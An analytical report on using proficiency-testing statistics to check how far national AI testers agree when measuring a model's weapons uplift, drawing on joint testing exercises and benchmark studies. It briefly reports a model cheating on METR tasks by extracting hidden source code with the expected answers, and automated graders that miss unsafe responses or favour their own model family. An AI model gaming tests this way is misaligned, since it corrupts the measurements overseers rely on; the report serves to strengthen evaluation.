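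Suppose the laboratory that reported 57 claimed a margin of 5, and the assigned value of 50 has a margin of 2. Its E<sub>n</sub> number is 7 / √(25 + 4) ≈ 1.30, which is unacceptable, although its z-score was fine. The result was accurate enough for the scheme, but the laboratory claimed too much precision. If it had claimed a margin of 8, its E<sub>n</sub> would have been 7 / √(64 + 4) ≈ 0.85, and it would have passed.

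A laboratory can therefore get a good E<sub>n</sub> score by stating a large uncertainty. Both scores matter because a customer needs a result whose stated uncertainty is realistic and small enough to be useful.

When the assigned value is itself uncertain, the organiser can add that uncertainty to the z-score calculation. The result is called a z′ score:

z′ = (x − a) / √(σ<sup>2</sup> + u<sup>2</sup>)

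Here u is the standard uncertainty of the assigned value, typically about half its expanded uncertainty. ISO 13528 recommends keeping u below about 0.3σ, or 1.2 in the lead example. The margin of 2 gives a u of about 1, so the ordinary z-score is adequate. If u were 3, the laboratory that reported 57 would score 7 / √(16 + 9) = 1.4 instead of 1.75. A less certain assigned value makes it harder to fail a laboratory, and an AI scheme could easily have this problem.

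These formulas also need numbers whose differences are meaningful. They could score a tester's estimate of how often a model completes a task, but not a verdict of "low", "medium" or "high" uplift, even if the tester wrote it as 1, 2 or 3. To score categories, the organiser compares each answer with the assigned one and uses expert judgement when they differ. It can also give participants many items and count their correct answers, or weight errors by their consequences. ISO's draft mentions an index that gives one point for a minor error and three for a serious one. The OPCW's scoring is similar but penalises false positives much more heavily.

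### Where the assigned value comes from

ISO's draft lists five common ways to set an assigned value:

- **Preparation:** the organiser adds a known amount of a substance to the item, as in the lead example.
- **Certified reference material:** the organiser uses a material whose value is already established and certified.
- **Reference laboratory:** one laboratory measures the item, usually with a better method than the participants have.
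- **Expert laboratories:** the organiser combines results from a group of laboratories with known expertise.
- **Participants' consensus:** the organiser calculates a value from the results of all the participants, or of a chosen subset.

A consensus value is cheap and needs no outside authority, but it can penalise the most accurate laboratory. If most participants lose a fifth of the lead while preparing the sample, their consensus will be 40 instead of the true value of 50. With σ still at 4, a laboratory that reports 50 scores (50 − 40) / 4 = 2.5 and gets a warning even though its result is correct. National AI testers could likewise agree on a wrong answer if they all used the same weak elicitation methods.

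When results are categories, an organiser can require a minimum share of participants, such as 80%, to agree before it accepts a consensus. This protects against a damaged or ambiguous item, but not against a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

ISO's draft is stricter about calibration, which means checking measuring instruments. Every assigned value in calibration must have metrological traceability, an unbroken chain of calibrations back to a recognised standard such as a unit of the International System, so a consensus among participants is not enough on its own.

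### Key comparisons between national measurement institutes

The chain of calibrations usually runs through a national measurement institute, which maintains a country's standards for quantities such as mass, time and voltage. These institutes have no higher laboratory to check their measurements, so they compare results with each other in "key comparisons" under an arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM).

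According to ISO's draft, such exercises are not usually called proficiency tests, because the participants' competence must be established in advance. Each institute receives a published degree of equivalence rather than a pass or fail. This consists of the institute's deviation from the comparison's reference value and the uncertainty of that deviation. The participants' own results often determine the reference value.

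For example, an institute's measurement of a one-kilogram weight might be 30 micrograms above the reference value, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms. A factory that weighs flour can ignore this difference, but a laboratory that calibrates precision balances may have to correct for it. Both can use the same published figure and set their own limits.

The CIPM arrangement and the accreditation system support each other. An accredited laboratory can trace its measurements to a national institute, and key comparisons show how closely that institute agrees with its foreign counterparts. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), lists a 2005 joint statement by the CIPM and ILAC on the worldwide acceptance of measurements under both arrangements.

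National AI testers, like these institutes, have no higher body that can mark their answers. Publishing how far each tester's results deviate from its peers' might suit them better than a pass mark. If state B knew that A's tester usually measured success rates ten percentage points below those of its peers, B could allow for this when it read A's reports. But measurement institutes start with agreed units and well-understood methods, and national AI testers do not yet have either for weapons uplift.

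## What happened when national institutes tested the same AI model?

The international network of national testers has published three joint exercises, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. None dealt with weapons, but they are the best public evidence of how closely official testers agree when they test the same model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for later exercises up to October 2026 and found none.

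### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download it, so the institutes could test the same model without the developer's help. They used public question sets, and their technical staff met every week. The table shows the model's scores, in per cent, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

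| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | not revised | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | not revised | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering, yet their first results differed by up to 6.5 points. They then shared their code and reviewed the model's responses together. Part of the difference came from the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text, which could miss a correct answer written in an unexpected format. Another part came from the limit on response length, which could cut the model off before it reached its answer.

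After the institutes fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. Its failure rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of its original failures came from the test set-up, not the model. A foreign government that saw only the first score would have had no reason to doubt it. The error was discovered because two other institutes had run the same test.

SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension. Some questions have no answer in the passage, which shows whether the model will make one up. The F1 score gives partial credit when the model's words overlap with the expected answer. If the expected answer is "1066" and the model writes "in 1066", half of its words match, and it scores about 0.67 out of 1.

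On this test the institutes deliberately prompted the model differently. The British and Singaporean institutes both gave it basic instructions, but Singapore added four examples and Britain gave none. The US institute also gave no examples, but it asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one.

The extra points may have come from reasoning, which could have helped the model understand the passages, or from precise instructions about format, which could raise F1 without any better understanding. The US institute changed both at once, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. The choice could still matter to a government. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80, only the American result would trigger the requirement.

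### What the stated uncertainties left out

The E<sub>n</sub> number, which divides a difference by the combined stated uncertainty, shows how large the SQuAD gap is. Here it compares two testers with each other, because there is no assigned value:

9.4 / √(0.4<sup>2</sup> + 0.3<sup>2</sup>) = 9.4 / 0.5 ≈ 19

A result of 1 or less is acceptable. The network did not define its plus-or-minus figures. If they are standard errors, they need to be doubled to give expanded uncertainties, which makes the result about 9, still far too large for chance to explain.

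On GSM8K, the American and British scores differ by 1.6 points. This gives an E<sub>n</sub> of about 2 if the uncertainty figures are expanded uncertainties, and about 1, which is borderline, if they are standard errors. They are more likely to be standard errors, because GSM8K's public test set has 1,319 problems, and a score of 96.4% on that many problems has a standard error of about 0.5 points, the same as the American figure.

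Even this calculation may overstate the role of chance. A standard error of this kind mostly reflects the chance selection of problems, and the institutes presumably used the same problems. The selection would then affect both scores in much the same way, so a gap of 1.6 points, or about 21 problems, may well have another cause. One possible cause is the worked examples, since the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight and scored 0.2 points apart, while the British institute apparently used others.

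The British SQuAD result was 73.3 ± 0.4. That uncertainty doesn't cover the choice of method, so it gives reason to expect a score between 73 and 74 only from another competent tester who copies the British method. An AI proficiency test that used E<sub>n</sub> scores would have to ask participants for an uncertainty that also covered their choice of method, and the pilot gives little guidance on how to calculate one.

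### The 2025 multilingual exercise

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore's institute sent the models up to 699 prompts in each language. Many of the prompts asked for help with crimes, private information or copyright violations, and others tried to trick the models into ignoring their instructions. Other members translated the prompts and judged the responses. Because Singapore ran nearly all of the tests, the exercise shows more about how members grade responses than about how they run tests.

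A third language model and at least one person who knew the language judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. The automated grader and the human graders disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was most frequent in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

Many of these disagreements were probably about what counts as a refusal, which matters less than whether a response is dangerous. In French, for example, the graders agreed on acceptability 97% of the time but disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases on two of the three sets of prompts.

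The Japanese institute published a full breakdown for 800 responses. The human and automated graders agreed on whether a response was acceptable in 741 of them, or about 93%. But the automated grader caught only 52 of the 111 responses that the human graders found unacceptable. It never rejected a response that the human graders accepted. An automated grader with the same weakness would make a model look safer than it is, and a high overall rate of agreement could hide the problem because most responses are harmless.

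The Japanese graders could see the automated verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with those verdicts. The true gap could therefore be larger.

Human graders were not fully consistent either. In Korea, four reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and one reviewer could reach a different verdict on rereading the same response. French and English graders also judged similar answers differently. When a model explained how someone might disable copyright protections, the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on and the English grader did not. Graders of weapons tasks would also have to judge how much detail is useful to an attacker.

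The right answer could also depend on the country. One prompt asked about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as a copyrighted work. The Canadian team pointed out that its copyright had expired in Canada, so the request was harmless there. A proficiency test organiser would have to settle such differences before setting an assigned value.

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, with the same settings as Singapore but slightly different computing environments. This was the part of the exercise most like a round robin. The published report doesn't list their scores alongside Singapore's, so readers can't tell how closely the three sets of results agreed.

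### The 2025 agent exercise

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to complete a task. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two automated graders disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time. These rates are higher than in the multilingual exercise, probably in part because a grader has to follow a long series of actions instead of reading one reply.

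Britain led the cybersecurity strand, which avoided most of this difficulty. Each task hid a short piece of text, called a flag, behind a security weakness, and the agent succeeded if it submitted that text. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open models, labelled Model E and Model F. The agents made ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level tasks from a set called Cybench and 79 mostly easier tasks from a set called Intercode. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in about 57% and 8%.

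These averages don't show how inconsistent the models were. On 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Model F did so on 45. A tester who tried each of these tasks once could easily record a failure where another recorded a success.

Ten attempts at a task give a tester a better chance of seeing a success than one attempt, but two testers can still get different results. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, each tester has about a 35% chance of seeing no success in ten attempts, so there is about a 45% chance that exactly one of them sees any success (2 × 0.35 × 0.65).

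Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one task named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed all ten times, probably because the test environment kept them from downloading a file that was freely available online. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The faults may have made both models' scores too low, though stronger models might have worked around them.

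### Why the cyber results do not compare the testers

The members that ran the cyber tests were Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the Office's part. All three began with the same baseline settings. Each then changed different things, including the randomness of the model's responses, the length limit, the instructions and the tools.

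This was a sensible way to divide the work of finding out which settings matter. But it does not measure between-tester variation, the spread that remains between testers after removing each tester's own random error. If, for example, Britain had raised the randomness setting while Australia took away a tool, a difference in their scores could have come from the settings or from how each institute ran its tests.

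Seah and colleagues fitted a statistical model with terms for the task, the AI model, the length limit, the tools, the instructions and the randomness, but not for the institute that ran the test. They found that greater randomness lowered Model E's success rate, while changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference.

Even the finding about randomness differs between publications. The full report attributes the decline to Model E in several places, but UK AISI attributes it to Model F in its summary, probably because it swapped the names. The error does little harm here, but a similar one could mislead a government that recognizes foreign findings and reads only the summary.

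The baseline runs may be more useful than anything the institutes have published so far. If all three ran the same 119 tasks with the same settings, their records already contain a small round robin. Publishing each institute's baseline scores separately would take almost no extra work and would give a first estimate of how much agent results vary between testers.

### Who designed the tests and who ran the models

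A government choosing whose findings to rely on may want to know which institutes have run such tests themselves. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each of the network's ten members did. The table counts the exercises in which each member led some part, ran a model, or designed something new, such as tasks or scoring methods. Leading also counts as design.

| Member | Led | Ran models | Designed |
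|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| US | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Singapore and Britain played the largest part in the exercises, and the institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. The US institute did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, although the testers used its software for the Cybench tasks. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for that exercise, but Singapore ran them. Canada translated and graded responses in both of the later exercises, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the exercises.

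These counts do not measure the institutes' skill. Adan and colleagues worked from documents, which may leave out some contributions, and they could not tell whether Canada and Kenya lacked the means to run models or had agreed to do other work. Still, the exercises provide no evidence about either institute's ability to run a model. A proficiency test would, because every participant would have to carry out the whole evaluation.

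### How far the exercises resemble proficiency tests

The pilot comes closest to a proficiency test. Three institutes tested the same model on the same question sets, and the network published each institute's results under its name. The pilot resembles the unscored pilot comparison that ISO's draft standard suggests for fields that are not ready for proficiency tests.

Scoring would have changed the outcome for Singapore. If an organiser had set an assigned value of 96 for GSM8K and a standard deviation of 2, Singapore's first result would have had a z-score of (89.9 − 96) / 2 ≈ −3.1, which is unacceptable. Its corrected result would have had a z-score of 0.1, but under the OPCW's rules on late corrections, the first result would have counted. In the pilot, the institutes instead compared notes until they found the error. That is a good way to improve a method, but it makes the final scores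 little evidence of how each institute performs on its own.

None of the exercises had an assigned value for the testers' results. GSM8K has an answer key, but it shows only whether the model solved each problem, not what score a competent tester should get for the model. The organisers also did not include a blank or a model with a hidden ability. Most of the questions came from public sources, so some may have been in the models' training data. The network said it chose question sets for the pilot that it thought were probably too easy for the model, because it wanted to learn how to test jointly.

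The exercises were also limited to mathematics, reading, languages, refusals, fraud and cybersecurity. None included a question set on biological or chemical weapons or a trial with human participants. An institute that runs cyber tasks well may have no biologists on its staff.

Joint work by the US and British institutes has come closer to testing for weapons uplift. In late 2024, they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, covering biological capabilities in both cases. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests, which lets them cover more ground. However, a third country cannot tell from these tests whether the two institutes would reach the same finding if each independently tested the same model for weapons uplift.

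## What would disagreement between national testers reveal?

Suppose five national testers evaluate the same model. Four report no meaningful weapons uplift, and the fifth reports that the model crosses the threshold. A government that reads only these findings cannot tell whether the fifth tester made a mistake or the other four missed something. The cause could be chance, a deliberately slanted report, or differences in model version, prompting, tools, marking or choice of threat. Most of these causes leave a recognisable pattern that testers can check for if they have kept the right records.

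### Chance, and the size of human trials

Any score from a limited number of attempts contains random error. If two testers each have a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(3<sup>2</sup> + 3<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 4.2. Their scores will differ by more than 8 points about 5% of the time, even if the testers do identical work.

Differences caused by random error don't last. If the testers repeat the exercise, the one that scored higher the first time is as likely as not to score lower the second time. Random error also halves when a tester makes four times as many independent attempts, so a gap that stays the same size as attempts accumulate probably has another cause.

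Chance affects trials with human participants much more than question sets run by computer, because the trials are slow and expensive to repeat. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Active Site trial, in which 153 beginners were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. They had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks.

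Nine successes are too few to show much. Using the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have lowered a beginner's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

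If five national testers each ran a trial like this on a model that doubled the odds, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one found a significant effect and at least one did not (1 − 0.64<sup>5</sup> − 0.36<sup>5</sup>). A government might conclude that some testers were better than others, even though all five had done equally good work.

Larger trials would help, but they would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 5% from one of 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs n people:

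n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90))<sup>2</sup> / 0.05<sup>2</sup> ≈ 435

Here 0.075 is the average of the two success rates. Each tester would need about 870 people, and five testers would need 4,350, which is 28 times as many as took part in the Active Site trial.

A tester can get more information from each participant by measuring progress as well as completion. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer pilot, unrelated to weapons, that measured how well participants did instead of whether they finished. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave each participant one of two Anthropic models and eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster. People with the newer model,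 Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A similar design might let uplift trials use fewer participants, though someone who gets further through a laboratory procedure without finishing it has not made anything.

### Different versions of the model, or different access

Two testers may disagree because they tested different versions of a model. A developer may update its model between their tests, or give one tester a version without safeguards while the other uses the public version. The results would then group by version or type of access, and transcripts from the public version would probably contain many more refusals.

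Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of a set of questions, but its safeguards make it refuse a quarter of them at random. A tester who gets the model without safeguards will record 60%, and one who gets it with safeguards will record 45%. If the second tester also reports the refusals, readers can recover the 60% by dividing 45% by 75%, the share of questions the model attempted. This correction is less reliable in practice because safeguards do not refuse at random. They should catch the most dangerous questions, which may also be the hardest.

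McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than those without, which suggests that the extra training to stop a model from refusing can damage its abilities.

Human trials are especially prone to changes in model version because they last so long. Participants in the Active Site trial got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. A second tester that followed the same protocol a year later would test different models. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models give better advice and cope better with badly written prompts. The second trial could therefore find more uplift even if the first tester had done nothing wrong.

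Testers can rule out a difference in model versions by comparing the developer's exact identifiers or, if they can download the model, by checking that their files are identical. If they use the model over the internet, they can also ask it the same harmless questions before and after the evaluation to see whether its behaviour has changed.

### Elicitation and tools

Differences in elicitation can change a single model's score by more than the gap between most models. The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same OpenAI model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, used a different harness for each score. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees and remembers.

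ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost. ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

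| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, the choice of harness changed the score by 80 points. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, so a tester with a weaker set-up has not necessarily spent less.

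In July, OpenAI had described the same problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation became long. With both problems fixed, the model scored 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from high scores on this test, but ARC Prize's own results for the later model support OpenAI's explanation. In a weapons test, a developer might prefer a low score because it would make the model easier to release, so testers should not count on developers to suggest the settings that bring out the most ability.

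Someone who compares scores without knowing which harness produced each one can easily misinterpret them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower score came from the standard harness. A government comparing two testers' reports could make the same mistake.

Which harness to use depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own features. The second purpose is usually more relevant to weapons uplift, because a determined user will look for the set-up that works best.

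A tester with weak elicitation should get lower scores than its peers on most models. The gap is likely to be widest on long tasks that need tools or memory, and narrowest on short factual questions. To confirm the cause, the other testers can run the model with the low scorer's set-up while the low scorer runs it with theirs. If the low scorer's results rise and the others' fall, the set-up is responsible.

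People can also fail to use a model well. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that models working alone often did better than beginners using the same models. Two human trials could therefore disagree because one tester trained its participants better in using AI.

### Graders

If testers disagree about open-ended answers but agree on multiple-choice questions, the graders are a likely cause. Testers can check this by marking each other's transcripts. The model does not have to run again, and because the testers are marking the same answers, any difference in the marks must come from the grading.

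Cohen's kappa is a better measure of agreement than a simple percentage because it accounts for agreement by chance. In the 2025 multilingual exercise, the Japanese institute's human and automated graders agreed on about 93% of responses. Because most responses were acceptable, two graders assigning verdicts at random, but at the same overall rates, would have agreed on about 81%. Kappa is therefore (0.926 − 0.814) / (1 − 0.814) ≈ 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

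Automated graders can also produce a pattern that looks like national bias. McCaslin and colleagues cite research finding that such graders recognise models from their own family and give them higher marks. A tester that used an American model as its grader might then unintentionally overrate American models and underrate Chinese ones. Re-marking a sample of the transcripts with a grader from another model family would expose this.

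### Scoring rules

Testers can agree on what happened in every attempt and still publish very different results if they score the attempts differently. METR (2026) had this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it usually does, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of the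 three estimates a robust measurement.

If three national testers had each chosen one of these rules, the highest result would have been at least 24 times the lowest, and none of the testers would necessarily have been wrong. Cheating is weak evidence of whether a model could do the intended work, though it might show that the model is good at breaking into computer systems. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so differences in elicitation could add to the disagreement.

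Human trials involve similar choices. In the Active Site trial, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which met the standard (P = 0.025). Two testers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the effect was significant, depending on which participants they counted.

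Rodriguez and colleagues found an even larger effect when they reconsidered one step of the trial, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had also requested incorrect ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted only people who used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which left 29. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate among those ready for the hands-on work was 21% of the original 56, or 41% of the 29. Laboratory skill looks like a much higher barrier under the original count.

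Disagreement about scoring is the easiest kind to resolve. Each tester applies the other's scoring rule to its own records, and if each then gets the other's original result, the difference in rules explains the disagreement.

### The choice of threat and threshold

Zhang and colleagues also compared beginners with and without language models, including several of the models available in the Active Site trial. Participants worked on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they did better than experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

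This interval does not overlap with the laboratory trial's, which had an upper bound of 2.62. The two figures measure different outcomes, so the comparison is rough. But a national tester that ran the first study might have reported large uplift, while one that ran the second might have reported no clear uplift. Both could be right about what they measured. Their disagreement would be evidence about the threat, showing that models helped beginners much more with planning and analysis than with laboratory work.

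If testers disagree because they assume different threats, their results on shared tasks should match and only their conclusions should differ. They can check this by running a few of each other's tasks. They should also say what kind of attacker they assume, because a model that helps a beginner may not help a trained biologist, or the reverse.

Testers that use different thresholds can reach opposite findings from almost identical scores. If one tester sets its threshold at 45% and another at 50%, a model that scores 47% with both will cross one threshold but not the other. Readers can tell that the thresholds caused the disagreement only if each tester publishes its score and threshold as well as its verdict.

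Verbal thresholds are worse because two testers can read the same words differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk policies of 12 AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. National testers that borrowed these thresholds would probably disagree about borderline models even if their measurements were perfect.

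### Deliberate slanting

A tester might understate the dangers of its own country's models or exaggerate those of a rival's. Either bias would appear as an error that depends on where the model comes from. Suppose that state A's tester scores its own country's model 10 points below the average of the other testers. If it also scores a foreign model 10 points below their average, weak elicitation would explain both results. If it agrees with the others about the foreign model, weak elicitation is a poor explanation. Differences in access are also a poor explanation, because A's tester probably has better access to its own country's models and should, if anything, find more ability in them. A round robin would need at least one model from each of two countries to show this pattern.

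Even a clear pattern would not prove intent, because an automated grader could also cause it. A government would first have to rule out the innocent explanations, and its case would be stronger if the same pattern appeared in several rounds.

A tester could also slant its findings without changing the scores, by describing a worrying score in reassuring words or publishing only the tests that came out well. McCaslin and colleagues warn about developers that report results only for models with safeguards in place, which makes the models look less dangerous. They also point to Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

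Registering the plan in advance makes both tactics harder. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began, and their analysis plan before they knew who had used models. After the trial ended, they lowered one success threshold to a fifth of its original value. They disclosed this change and made it before they knew who had been in which group, so readers can see that they did not choose the new threshold to favour one side.

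A developer may also be able to influence a report. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions because of the review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If a national tester had a similar agreement, a foreign government would need to know, because the scores would not show that a conclusion had been blocked.

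### An invented round robin

In a hypothetical example, five testers run the same weapons-related tasks on the same model and record success rates of 42%, 43%, 44%, 45% and 61%, each with a standard error of 3 points.

The mean is 47, and the squared differences from it are 25, 16, 9, 4 and 196, which add up to 250. Dividing by four (one less than the number of testers) gives a variance of 62.5. Part of this is the testers' own random error, which has a variance of 3<sup>2</sup> = 9. The rest is between-tester variation:

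√(62.5 − 9) = √53.5 ≈ 7.3

The testers therefore differ by much more than their stated errors can explain. Chance alone would produce a spread this wide about once in 70,000 such exercises. But without the fifth tester, the estimate of 7.3 would fall to zero, because the variance of the other four results is only 1.7, less than expected from random error alone.

Suppose the organiser scores the testers, taking the median, 44, as the assigned value and setting a standard deviation of 5 for the scheme. The first four testers get z-scores between −0.4 and 0.2 and pass. The fifth gets (61 − 44) / 5 = 3.4, which is unacceptable.

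The fifth tester's z-score of 3.4 could come from a mistake, such as using a lenient grader, counting cheating as success, or giving the model questions from its training data. But the tester may also have found a better way to prompt the model, as the provider adapter did with Astra, in which case its result is the most accurate of the five.

The organiser could find out by giving the fifth tester's set-up to the other four. If they also got about 60% with it, and experts who read the transcripts agreed that the successes were genuine, 61 would be a better assigned value than 44. The other four testers' original scores would then have z-scores between −3.8 and −3.2, so all four would fail.

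A scheme that relied on consensus could therefore penalise the one tester that had found a danger. A tester that expected its peers to report about 44% would also have a reason to stop improving its elicitation, or to report a lower figure than it had found. The organiser could reduce this incentive by investigating any unusually high result before scoring anyone. It should investigate low results as well.

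### When agreement misleads

If all five testers had scored about 44%, the exercise would have looked successful, yet the model's real ability could still have been about 60%. Testers that use the same software, question set or automated grader can all make the same error, and averaging their results does not remove it. The average of five independent results, each with a standard error of 3 points, has a standard error of only 1.3 points, so an average with a shared error of 16 points would still look very precise.

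Five testers that all used the standard harness at low effort would have agreed on a score near 17.5% for Astra, even though it scored 98% at the same effort in the other harness. National testers already share some tools. Britain's institute built an evaluation package called Inspect, which Zhang and colleagues used to run and mark several of their question sets. Shared software makes results easier to compare and probably removes many small errors, but a fault in it would affect every tester that used it.

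Very close agreement can be a warning that the testers' errors are not independent. In the invented round robin, four testers with independent errors of 3 points would get results as close together as 42, 43, 44 and 45 only about 9% of the time. Such close agreement is weak evidence on its own, and the reason may be harmless, such as a shared set of questions whose selection affected all four scores equally. But it would justify asking what else the four testers had in common.

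An organiser could separate the two kinds of agreement by running the exercise twice. In the first round, all testers would use the same settings, so any differences would come from how carefully they worked. In the second, each tester would build its own set-up and try to get the highest genuine score. Agreement in the second round would be much better evidence about the model, especially if the testers had not shared code or prompts beforehand.

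### Records that let someone trace a cause

A government or organiser can investigate a disagreement only if the testers kept enough detail.

| Possible cause | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Chance | The number of attempts and the result of each |
| Version or access | The exact version, the dates of testing and the safeguards in place |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, limits and the code of the harness |
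| Graders | Full transcripts, grading instructions and every mark |
| Scoring rules | How the tester treated refusals, cheating and missing data |
| Threat or threshold | The attacker and threat considered, the threshold and the date the tester set it |
| Slanting | A plan registered in advance and a list of every test, including unpublished ones |

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose for reports on chemical and biological tests, covers most of this. They wrote its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A report gets full, half or no credit on each. To get full credit on thresholds, for example, it must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the tester chose them before running the test. A report should also include a measure of agreement between graders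 and any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

STREAM measures only the quality of the report, so a clear account of a bad test can score well. Its first version covers question sets and similar automated tests, and McCaslin and colleagues say it is not sufficient for human trials.

Much of this information is too sensitive to publish. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) observe that outside tests for weapons uplift almost never come with a published protocol or a reason for the threshold. They propose three levels of disclosure for research papers. Researchers would publish their evidence where safe, and otherwise show it to approved reviewers in confidence. If they could do neither, they could still describe their work but could not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold of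 concern.

A government could apply the same rule to recognition. If A's tester let B's experts examine its prompts and transcripts in a secure room, B could check for the causes listed in the table. If the tester refused even this, B could not tell a careful negative finding from a careless one and could reasonably decline to rely on the report.

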